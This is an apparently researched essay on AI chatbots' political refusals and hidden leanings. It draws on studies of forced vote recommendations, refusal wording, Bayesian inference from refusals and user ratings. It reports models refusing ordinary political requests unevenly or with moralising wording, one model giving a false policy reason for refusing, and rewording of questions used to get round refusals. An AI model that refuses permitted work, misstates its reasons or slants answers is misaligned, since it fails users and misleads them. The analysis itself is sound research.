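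Deliberate censorship is hardest to establish from replies alone, and the evidence for it is much stronger in China than in the United States. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators audit companies and can penalise them. Pan and Xu point out that the version of ChatGLM they tested, which predates the rules, refused far less than the other Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

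DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so the Board could run the models on Google's cloud with the cloud's own filters off. The models still refused at least 30% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused these refusals. Developers abroad who build on these models may get the same refusals, whatever their local law.

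American accusations of deliberate bias usually rely on who makes the models. In a speech after the November 2026 midterms, Vance said that the creators of nearly every powerful model were extremely progressive and would "embed their worldview" in its answers. The New Republic's *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* replies that there is no evidence of such a plan. It also describes a 2018 fault in Twitter's search that left about 600,000 accounts out of its suggestions. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, conceded that the effect across the parties "was not impartial". A system can therefore treat parties unequally without anyone planning it, and the unequal treatment still needs fixing.

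A company's intent may soon matter legally. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" could qualify as consumer fraud. A count of mismatched pairs can show that a company's model refuses one side more often, but proving that the company had an ideological objective would require internal instructions, training guidelines or testimony.

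Developers can remove a gap without knowing its cause, either by answering both sides or by refusing both. GPT-5.2 treated the Board's two groups of governments almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests to criticise either group. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast treated them equally by refusing none of these requests, which is better for users who want a flyer. But these two models were also the least likely to refuse when the Board asked for arguments or satire in favour of violence against leaders. Gemini 3 Flash supplied a justification for violence 46% of the time. Developers who want equal treatment with few refusals therefore still have to decide which requests the model should refuse for everyone.

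## Political leanings that a refusal leaves in place

A chatbot that refuses both parties' supporters equally often can still favour one party in the answers it gives. Training it not to name a preference removes the clearest sign of a leaning but may leave the leaning in place.

### What the training changes

Developers who want a model to avoid giving opinions train it on requests for opinions, rewarding "I don't take sides on the minimum wage" and penalising "Yes, it should rise". This directly changes how the model responds to such requests, but it may do little to change which facts the model includes when a student asks what happened to jobs after a city raised its minimum wage.

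A chatbot has to decide which arguments to include and which values to emphasise, as the technology journalist Vivek points out. Suppose a model knows four good facts in favour of a higher minimum wage and four against, and has room for only four. If it ignored which side each fact helped, it would include two of each on average. A model that leans left might include three in favour and one against. Every fact would be true and the model would have expressed no opinion, so only a reader who knew the omitted facts could notice the slant.

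If the model had not been trained to refuse, that reader could have asked whether it supported a rise, been told "yes", and read its other answers more sceptically. A refusal removes this warning, which is what critics object to when they say that refusals conceal bias. They assume that the model still has a leaning when it refuses, and that the leaning affects its other answers. There is better evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

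### Claude Opus 4 and the missing arguments

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far arguments in a prompt change a model's position. They took 107 debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, and wrote six neutral prompts for each. Every prompt told the model to choose A or B, and half listed the positions in reverse order. They ran each prompt 15 times without arguments, then with arguments for one side only, with a three-to-one mix, and with equal numbers for both sides.

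When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose. It refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism, 74.4% on reparations for slavery, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on legal abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. With arguments in the prompt, Opus 4 almost never refused, even when both sides had the same number.

Gun control is still contested when arguments about it are added to the prompt, so these refusals depended on the prompt's form as well as its subject. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic deliberately trained Opus 4 to refuse questions about its political views. If so, the training worked when the question appeared alone but not when arguments accompanied it. Many chatbots now add web search results to the prompt before replying, so ordinary use may resemble the condition in which the refusals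 disappeared.

It's less clear that the refusals hid a fixed political view. When a prompt contains arguments, the model may treat its task as judging which are stronger. Opus 4's positions also shifted more with the arguments than those of the other four models tested on all 107 issues. The few choices it made without arguments do suggest a leaning. On gun control, it refused in 75 of 90 replies and chose the position in favour in 13 of the other 15. On reparations, it chose the position in favour in 16 of its 23 choices. But each prompt produced 15 replies per issue, so a single wording could account for nearly all the gun-control answers.

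### Forced choices in 479 races

On 21 October 2026, the design studio Convovo ran a similar test on two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. It asked each model, through the API with web search on, whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. Convovo told the models to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

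News reports said that GPT picked Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok picked Republicans in 92%. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) recalculated those percentages from Convovo's published data and found that they leave out refusals and other candidates.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other replies | 13 | 24 |
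| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Favoured party's share of two-party choices | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Favoured party's share of all replies | 75.3% | 66.2% |

Convovo's method is mostly sound. Convovo asked about each race three times without supplying a list of candidates, had people classify unclear replies, and published its code and every reply. Convovo, whose director is Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, works on conversational AI and benefits from the publicity, but neither IBTimes UK nor 林 mentions an outside sponsor.

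Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't read. If those were standing instructions from Grok's developer, they could have contributed to the model's preference for Republicans.

The percentages also measure how consistent a preference is, and say little about its strength. Suppose a model gives each candidate a score and names whoever scores higher. If the Democrat's lead averages *μ*, and varies from race to race with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

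share of Democrats chosen = Φ(*μ*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 97.4% requires *μ* to be about 1.9 times *σ*, but both could be tiny. A model with a slight preference for nearly every Democrat would produce the same 97% as a devoted partisan, and its ordinary answers might be close to neutral.

### What the models searched for

Convovo's records of the models' searches are more relevant to ordinary answers. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. According to IBTimes UK, Parikh said GPT searched more often for the Democrat and sometimes overlooked the Republican. Grok was more likely to search for both, but it cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied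 heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

A chatbot that searched this way would give a voter a slanted comparison even if it never recommended anyone. However, Convovo recorded these searches while demanding a choice, and the consumer apps may search differently when a user only wants to compare candidates.

Parikh also turned search off for 30 races and supplied the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning it comes from training, while Grok's comes from its search terms and sources.

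His conclusion about GPT is reasonable, but the one about Grok goes too far. Grok's preference for Republicans seemed to disappear because Grok stopped answering, and a refusal doesn't show that a model has no preference. The larger version of this test has the same problem, since 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Turning off search and supplying names at the same time also makes it hard to tell which change caused the refusals.

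### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer connection with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". Most people use ChatGPT itself, which declines to tell them how to vote. The Princeton audit supports OpenAI on this point, since it found almost no outright recommendations in ChatGPT before the November election.

Parikh says that simple changes to the question got recommendations from consumer apps that otherwise refused, and that these largely matched his earlier results. Some voters get a recommendation without trying to get around a refusal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for progressive groups' voter guides and help with strategic voting. Claude advised her to vote for the mayor, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

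Before Israel's 2026 election, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused when a journalist asked whom to vote for, then offered to go through his policy preferences. ynet's *מול אותן עמדות, המלצות שונות* reports that he gave all four the same answers. ChatGPT and Claude put Gadi Eisenkot's party first, Gemini chose the alliance of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, and Grok chose Yair Golan's Democrats. One voter's profile can't establish that any of these chatbots is biased, but the disagreement shows that they weighed his answers differently, which he couldn't have learned from their initial refusals.

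OpenAI's reply also covers only some of the questions voters ask. In a Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK, 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted to know candidates' policy positions and 40% wanted help choosing. A rule against recommendations does not change the answers about policy positions.

The Princeton researchers measured slant in ChatGPT's answers on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican. According to CITP Blog, before the election, turning memory on changed an answer's slant by about 0.1 points more than ordinary variation, and on average moved it slightly towards the user's own party. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely changed. This is good evidence that a slant can reach users without a recommendation, although the effect is small. The comparison doesn't show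 how far ChatGPT leans when memory is off.

When ChatGPT began naming better matches after the election, most of them were Democrats, according to CITP Blog. That could reflect a leaning ChatGPT already had, or the priorities in the questions, such as the cost of childcare, if Democrats had more to offer on them.

### Preferences behind a high refusal rate

A chatbot that rarely recommends anyone may still have a favourite. In January 2026, researchers in Spain put 61 questions to five chatbots in four languages, each time asking which party to vote for given a concern such as housing. ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of its answers and Grok in 35.8%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity refused more than 90% of the time. Yet the Socialist party, PSOE, was the most frequent recommendation on every platform, according to Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *What if AI decides your vote?*

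Each chatbot was asked 244 questions, so the three cautious ones made fewer than 25 recommendations each. PSOE also led the government at the time, so the chatbots may have found more material about its policies. The result is weak evidence of a left-wing bias, but it suggests that a high refusal rate is a poor guide to what a chatbot will recommend when it answers.

A model's own position also doesn't reliably predict which parties it will recommend. Danish researchers found that chatbots' views cluster near those of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. But when the researchers asked for advice on behalf of fictitious voters, the chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance, as the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives or Venstre,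 two established centre-right parties. So even if a chatbot had stated its views, users might have guessed wrongly about how it would advise them.

### Presenting both sides and choosing one

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested which side's arguments chatbots present. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, also leaned left more often than not, despite being marketed as conservative alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

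These figures measure which arguments a model selects, and that selection could show a leaning even when the model refuses to take a side. But the Post limited answers to 30 words. A model that would cover both sides in 300 words may have room for only one in 30, so the 80% figure probably overstates how one-sided GPT-5.5's usual answers are. Some questions were also poor tests of whether an answer leans left or right. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and many Republicans would give the supposedly left-leaning answer, "no".

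Critics have also objected that the Post's measure could miss bias. A model that always presents both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose would get a perfect score for balance, though few people would call it neutral. Gemini's score of 93% doesn't rule out such a leaning. Asking Gemini to choose may not reveal one either, since the version Brookings tested refused every quiz question.

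A political preference that the model never reveals does readers little harm if the model presents both sides' arguments equally well. The preference matters more in tasks where the model has to choose without telling the user, such as cutting a long report to five points or deciding which search results to open. Neither the Post's measure nor a quiz about the model's opinions covers these tasks.

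### Does an unvoiced leaning do less harm?

Developers can reasonably argue that a leaning does less harm if the chatbot never turns it into a recommendation. A hurried voter can copy a recommended name onto the ballot, while someone who reads a slightly slanted comparison still has to weigh it and may know things the chatbot left out. The small differences in the Princeton audit fit this argument.

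However, users can easily recognise and discount a recommendation, while a slanted selection of facts looks like plain information. Users do sometimes notice the slant, though. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning one. The selection of facts also reaches more people, since in Pew's figures 76 users want policy positions for every 40 who want help choosing. If a recommendation shifts votes by *d* per user, slanted information would have the same total effect on the election by shifting them 40/76 as much, or about 0.53*d* per user.

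Regulators haven't settled which of these is worse. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from recommending candidates partly because it feared hidden bias, according to ynet, but the ban doesn't remove any bias from the rest of the answer. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy treats concealment as possible fraud, but it targets ideological objectives, and a leaning that a model absorbed from its training data may not be anyone's objective. The New Republic also raises the concern that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological.

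Existing experiments don't settle the question. In a University of Washington experiment, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from ChatGPT, and both groups moved towards the chatbot's side when it was deliberately given a liberal or conservative bias. This shows that a slanted chatbot can influence people who disagree with it. But because the bias was deliberate, the effect may be larger than that of an ordinary product. Comparing a biased chatbot with a neutral one also doesn't isolate the effect of an explicit recommendation.

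A better experiment would randomly assign voters to four versions of the same chatbot and measure how far each group's voting intentions move towards the favoured candidate.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced facts | A | B |
| Slanted facts | C | D |

The difference C − A is the effect of an unvoiced leaning, and B − A is the effect of a recommendation alone. If developers are right, C − A should be much smaller than B − A. If a recommendation puts people on their guard, as critics suggest, D could be smaller than C. The slant would have to match what researchers measure in real products, because an exaggerated slant would bias the results towards the critics' view.

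Developers could also test whether training a model to withhold its opinions leaves its leaning in place. They would have the model do the same comparisons, summaries and searches before and after the training, and measure the slant each time. If the slant fell along with the stated opinions, the training would have reduced the leaning as well as hiding it. Outside researchers could run the same test on an open model that they train themselves.

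## What users may infer from a refusal

Users often miss a slant in an answer, but they almost always notice a refusal and may wonder what caused it. Fisher and colleagues count this visibility as an advantage because it leaves "little room for misinterpretation". The refusal itself is clear, but users can still misread the reason for it. Someone who asks for a speech against gun control and gets "I can't help with that" may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the subject is dangerous, that the chatbot takes them for an extremist, or that its developer supports gun control and won't admit it.

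### How an omission carries meaning

People often mean more than they say. The philosopher Paul Grice called this extra meaning conversational implicature and gave the standard account of it in 1975. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough for the purpose. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for a reason. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writing a reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The teacher must know how good the candidate is at philosophy, so the reader concludes that the candidate is not very good at it.

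A user can reason about a refusal in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a short speech against a planned asylum centre, and the chatbot replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. It's important to discuss asylum with respect and to avoid harmful stereotypes. I'd be happy to write something more balanced instead."

| Phrase | What the user may infer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | Something prevented the chatbot from helping | People apologise for things they regret |
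| "but I can't" | The request is forbidden | The chatbot writes speeches all the time, so "can't" must mean "may not" |
| "help with that" | Asylum, this side of the debate or persuasive speeches in general may be off limits | "That" doesn't identify the problem |
| "It's important to discuss asylum with respect" | The request was disrespectful | A respectful person wouldn't need the reminder |
| "and to avoid harmful stereotypes" | Opposing the centre amounts to stereotyping | The request contained no stereotypes |
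| "something more balanced instead" | Arguing one side is worse than presenting both | "Instead" presents the alternative as an improvement |

None of these inferences appears in the reply itself. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature, something implied but not stated, by adding a few words that don't contradict what was already said. Adding "I don't write speeches for either side of this debate, and there's nothing wrong with asking" would cancel most of the inferences in the table.

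A chatbot may not be able to imply anything in Grice's sense, which requires the speaker to intend the listener to draw the inference. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that they may not be the kind of agent that can apologise. The reminder about stereotypes could likewise be an echo of training examples rather than a judgement of this user. But the user sees only the words, which would be insulting if a person had written them.

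### The wording of real refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals using pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. In this field, a refusal threatens the other person's "face", the self-image they want others to respect. People usually soften the threat with apologies, hedges or explanations. To find out whether chatbots do the same, the researchers gave 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models, counting a model's reasoning and standard modes separately. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,200.

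Their taxonomy has three layers. One records whether the model did what the user asked, which it failed to do in 77% of cases. The next records the main reason the model gave for not complying:

| Reason | Typical wording | Share of refusals | Who or what seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% | Unclear |
| Capacity | "I don't have emotions or personal desires." | 1% | The chatbot's limits |
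| Policy | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% | The developer |
| Ethics | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% | The user's request |

The last layer records how the model worded the refusal. About 90% of refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. Most models said that the request was wrong in more than half of their refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 91%. Models also offered other help in 55% of refusals and supplied some in 39%. Under this scheme, the reply about the asylum centre is an explicit refusal on ethical grounds, with an apology, a statement of principle and an offer of a supposedly better alternative.

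Even a sympathetic refusal can sound like an accusation. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that a user having thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues classed this as empathy but noted that it also treats the request as a symptom. That may be reasonable for a question about stabbing, but a user who got similar advice after asking for a speech about immigration would have good reason to be offended.

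OpenAI's GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and usually gave no reason, whereas GPT-5.3 apologised in 4% and gave an ethical reason in 87%. Anthropic's models also stopped apologising, although their refusals were already moralising in early 2024. Users of recent models are therefore less likely to wonder why they were refused, but more likely to feel blamed.

Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (published in a 2026 issue of *New Media & Society*), found a similar moral tone with a different method. Zappavigna analyses a collection of chatbot refusals of "unsafe" requests for tenor, meaning how wording sets up the relationship between speaker and listener, and groups the relevant language features under positioning, tuning and orienting. Zappavigna identifies value judgements using appraisal, a linguistic framework for describing evaluative language.

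Zappavigna found that refusals open apologetically but then go further and judge what is proper. They reduce values to stock attitudes and advise users on what is "important" and "not appropriate". A chatbot that tells an adult what is important is acting somewhat like a teacher, which helps explain why a polite refusal can still seem condescending.

Neither study shows how chatbots word political refusals in general. Li and colleagues used only prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and just ten of the 200 were about elections. A model that scolds someone for requesting help with a crime may still be civil when asked about the minimum wage. Some of the labels given to the replies are also uncertain. When the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, it identified only 6 of the 20 replies that people said suggested the user do something better.

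Li and colleagues didn't ask users how they interpreted the refusals either. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in how people perceived four styles of denial, so wording does affect users. But that doesn't establish what people infer from a political refusal.

If a developer wants its chatbot to decline a political request, a policy reason seems the least insulting because it puts the responsibility on the company, but the reason also has to be true. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models said they refused to criticize any political figure but criticized others. A user who discovered this would probably trust the next explanation less.

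### What a refusal says about the system

Users can also treat a refusal as evidence about how the system behaves, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be even-handed or one-sided. An even-handed system refuses 10% of requests from each side. A one-sided system refuses 30% of requests from side A and 2% from side B. The user makes one request for each side, and the system refuses A and helps B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is one-sided is now

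(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.294 / 0.384 ≈ 77%

The same calculation for each possible result gives:

| Request for A | Request for B | Chance if even-handed | Chance if one-sided | Probability of one-sidedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Helped | 0.09 | 0.294 | 77% |
| Refused | Refused | 0.01 | 0.006 | 38% |
| Helped | Helped | 0.81 | 0.686 | 46% |
| Helped | Refused | 0.09 | 0.014 | 13% |

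Refusing both requests lowers the user's suspicion from 50% to 38%, because a one-sided system would rarely refuse B.

Most users never make the second request. A user who sees only the refusal of A should put the probability of one-sidedness at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%, almost as high as after the full comparison. The figure is high partly because the user has considered only bias against A. If the user instead starts with a 50% chance that the system is even-handed, 25% that it is biased against A and 25% that it is biased against B, the same refusal raises the probability of bias against A to 58%. A partisan who never considers bias against the other side will therefore find a single refusal too convincing.

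The calculations for two requests assume that, for a given type of system, refusing A makes a refusal of B no more or less likely. A filter that blocks certain subjects violates this assumption. Suppose the even-handed system refuses both sides on 10% of subjects and helps both sides on the rest. It then refuses both requests with probability 0.10 instead of 0.01, and two refusals lower the probability that the system is one-sided to about 6%. But this even-handed system never refuses just one side, so refusing A and helping B would rule it out.

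Consistent refusal is therefore good evidence of even-handedness, especially when a system follows a rule, but a single exception counts more against a rule that is supposed to have none. Models apply rules imperfectly, so one exception isn't conclusive. If a system refuses ten requests in a row, the user should doubt both original hypotheses, since either would make that very unlikely. A better guess is that the system refuses nearly all political requests.

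### People who stay out of political disputes

Experiments on people show that listeners infer hidden opinions from silence. In the 11 experiments in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022), 4,383 participants judged people who avoided taking sides on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration.

In one experiment, a judge, a businessman or a state representative said that an issue was complex and that they couldn't take a side. Participants rated the speaker's real opinion from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average rating was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative. The same words made the speaker seem to disagree with either audience, presumably because a speaker who agreed would have had no reason to hide it.

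Speakers also lost more trust by declining to take sides than by openly disagreeing. Participants who shared the audience's view rated a businessman who declined to take sides 3.25 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.01 for one who opposed them outright. In a game with real money, 61% of participants preferred a partner who had disagreed with them about guns to one who had declined to take a side. But another group of participants, who could not choose their partner, cooperated with the two types at nearly the same rate (73% and 71%).

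In the study most relevant to chatbots, an experiment on excuses, participants imagined a new acquaintance declining to take sides on gun control in a group of friends who shared the participant's opinion.

| What the acquaintance said | Inferred opposition (−3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed openly | 1.52 | 5.29 |
| Gave no reason for declining | 0.81 | 4.46 |
| Cited a rule against talking politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 |
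| Saw good arguments on both sides | 0.27 | 4.97 |
| Didn't know enough to have an opinion | 0.23 | 5.04 |

Citing a rule did almost nothing to stop participants from inferring that the acquaintance had a hidden opinion. Saying that both sides had merit worked much better, and it also made the acquaintance seem better informed than open disagreement did. Claiming ignorance earned slightly more trust but made the acquaintance look much less competent. Developers might take this as mild support for balanced answers over refusals, though a balanced answer contains the arguments, while the acquaintance only mentioned that they existed.

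Silver and Shaw attribute the distrust to a suspicion that people who don't take sides are hiding their views for strategic reasons. In one test, participants trusted a judge who called himself neutral more when he was about to retire (3.86) than when he was seeking re-election (3.19). In another, a businesswoman running for office wouldn't take a side on border security. Her trust score was 3.04, but it rose to 5.02 when participants also read that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral.

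This last result counts against the simpler explanation that people distrust anyone who doesn't care about an issue. If indifference were the whole problem, proof that the businesswoman was neutral should have made her less trusted. Pacific Standard's *Political Passion Inspires Trust* does support the simpler explanation. It describes five studies by Julian Zlatev of Harvard Business School in which people trusted those with strong feelings on social issues, even opponents. Both effects could still exist, because someone who has thought hard about border security may remain undecided.

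In another set of 11 studies, Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia, Ruttan and DeCelles distinguished claiming to be neutral from leaving the conversation. Adams told Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, that participants judged people who claimed neutrality to be about as immoral as opponents. But they rated people who completely opted out as highly as people who agreed with them, according to the Rotman School of Management. This seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's results, in which openly staying out of an issue backfired. The difference may depend on what the researchers measured, since someone can seem decent without seeming candid. It may also depend on whether listeners think opting out is appropriate in the situation.

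### Can the results apply to a chatbot?

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with a chatbot that declines political questions, so applying their results to chatbots is extrapolation. The distrust that Silver and Shaw describe requires a hidden opinion and a motive for hiding it. Users may doubt that a chatbot has opinions, but they can easily attribute some to the company that trained it. The company also has an obvious motive to stay silent, because it wants to keep customers from both parties.

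The audience also differs. Silver and Shaw's speakers faced groups with a known opinion, and participants inferred that the speaker held the opposite one. A chatbot answers millions of people who disagree with each other. Silver and Shaw suspect that a mixed audience would still notice that the speaker was hiding an opinion but struggle to tell which one. However, a chatbot talks to each user separately, and one with memory may already know the user's politics. That user might well take a refusal as disagreement.

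The conversation around a refusal probably also affects what users infer from it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in mental health support through 53 survey responses and follow-up interviews. It treats a refusal as an experience that develops over the conversation. If a chatbot has helped a user with politics for an hour, a sudden refusal may seem more suspicious than one at the start.

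The best reason to expect less distrust of chatbots that refuse is that people may excuse silence when it is part of a professional role. Silver and Shaw suggest that people may forgive it from judges, senior officials and journalists, whose jobs require impartiality. They didn't test this, and their examples included a judge whose silence participants still took as a sign of a hidden opinion. A chatbot could gain a similar role if users learned to expect it to be equally reticent with everyone, whatever their politics.

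### Does silence favour the stronger side?

A refusal may affect the dispute even if users infer nothing from it. Fisher and colleagues, citing the philosopher Iwasa, argue that inaction can't be neutral because taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In international conflicts, for example, they say neutrality often benefits the stronger country. Dai and colleagues write that refusals "subtly" shape public discourse, although their audit measured refusals, not their effects on debate.

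Whether the argument holds for chatbots depends on who would have used the help. Suppose a council receives 80 letters for a new road and 20 against it, so opponents write 20% of the letters. Here are three things that could happen if a chatbot helped both sides:

| Extra letters with the chatbot's help | Total for and against | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each side | 90 and 30 | 25% |
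| Half as many again for each side | 120 and 30 | 20% |
| 40 for, 5 against | 120 and 25 | 17% |

Compared with helping both sides, refusing both lowers the opponents' share in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and raises it in the bottom row. Refusal therefore favours the stronger side only if the weaker side would have gained proportionately more from the help. That is plausible when only one side has paid writers, but less so when the stronger side's supporters also use chatbots more. Researchers don't seem to have measured which is more common.

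The argument that refusal favours the stronger side is most convincing for protests against governments. A government can publish its case without a chatbot, while a protester may have no other help with a flyer, so a rule against making political flyers for anyone would still burden the protester more. The argument is weaker when "the stronger side" could mean the larger group, the richer one or the one defending current law. If a ballot measure to change the law is already ahead, for example, refusing to help either side favours change.

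Iwasa's argument also doesn't show that answering is better than refusing. If no response is completely neutral, then a balanced answer isn't either, and a developer has to compare the effects of answering and refusing. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent.

### What an announced rule changes

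Developers can reply that a refusal tells users very little if it follows a rule that the company has announced and applies to everyone. Bayes' rule supports this. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the developer considers one topic especially dangerous. How far a refusal should change the user's mind depends on the ratio

P(refusal | *H*) / P(refusal | not *H*)

If a chatbot refuses every contested question, both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. The refusal then gives the user no reason to believe *H*. It also provides no information about the developer's opinion on abortion or about the person asking.

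Actual refusal rates vary widely by subject. *Framing the Narrative* reports that one Claude model refused 72% of prompts on abortion but 4.5% on Gaza. If the developer's caution about a subject raised its refusal rate that much, a refusal would be 16 times as likely on a subject the developer considered delicate as on one it did not (0.72 / 0.045 = 16). A refusal would then be strong evidence that the developer considered the subject delicate, but much weaker evidence of which side the developer favoured.

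Users also need to know that a rule exists. Google announced its limits on election questions in 2024, but someone who hadn't heard of them could have taken Gemini's refusal to name the winner of the 2020 election as a sign that the result was in doubt. Silver and Shaw's excuse experiment suggests that mentioning a rule when refusing may not be enough, because listeners can suspect that the speaker made it up for the occasion. A company can at least link to a rule it published earlier, and users can check whether the chatbot applies it to both sides.

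Even when a chatbot applies a rule uniformly, users can infer something from which questions the rule covers. Read the Sequences' *Pretending To Be Wise* argues that neutrality is "a definite judgment" because it claims that the evidence favours neither side. A chatbot that refuses to say who won the 2020 election, just as it refuses to say who should win the next one, could therefore suggest that the result is a matter of opinion. It can avoid this by saying that Joe Biden won in 2020 and that it doesn't recommend candidates to anyone.

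## How users rate refusals, hedged answers and boilerplate

Users may simply dislike being refused, whatever they infer about a chatbot's motives. Developers have a commercial reason to care, since annoyed users can switch to another product. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings, so what users like affects how future models answer.

Researchers have good evidence on how people rate refusals and on how they rate political answers, but much less on how they rate refusals of political questions. The two main studies of refusals include few political requests or don't report how many they include, and the largest study of political answers includes no refusals. Estimating how much users mind a chatbot refusing to discuss abortion, for example, therefore requires combining evidence from both kinds of study.

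### Refusals against answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two models, and pick the better one or call a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt, to study how users judged refusals.

Pasch classified replies by how much they withheld and why. A refusal withholds the answer, while a disclaimer states a reservation and then attempts the task. Either is ethical if the model cites safety, law or propriety, and technical if it cites a limitation such as having no live data. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model on them to label the rest. The small model correctly labelled 88% of the replies held back for testing.

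| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their contests, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. After controlling for which models were competing, the length of each reply and how closely it matched the prompt, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

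Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they strike users as overcautious, evasive or patronising. This is plausible, but Chatbot Arena doesn't record why people vote as they do. The two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts, so users compare them with different alternatives. If a user asks for today's gold price and neither model has live data, a response that admits this is compared with a guess, whereas a refusal to write a rude joke is compared with the joke the user asked for.

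Disclaimers did much better than refusals. The 38% win rate for ethical disclaimers is somewhat inflated because some of their opponents had refused outright, but they still won 27% of contests against ordinary answers, nearly seven times the rate for ethical refusals. Users evidently mind a reservation far less when an answer follows it.

The penalty also shrank when the request was clearly objectionable, though refusals still lost far more often than they won. Among prompts that drew ethical refusals, refusals won 11% of contests on the 796 that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged and 7% on the 1,859 it didn't. They won 15% on prompts flagged as illicit and 17% on those flagged as hate speech, though the hate speech figure rests on only 41 cases.

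Wording also made some difference. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a nine-point rise in the win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a 1.6-point rise. Pasch recommends avoiding formulaic refusals and adding reasons or alternatives. But the lengths were not randomly assigned, and longer refusals may have done better because they contained some useful information, which a longer apology would lack.

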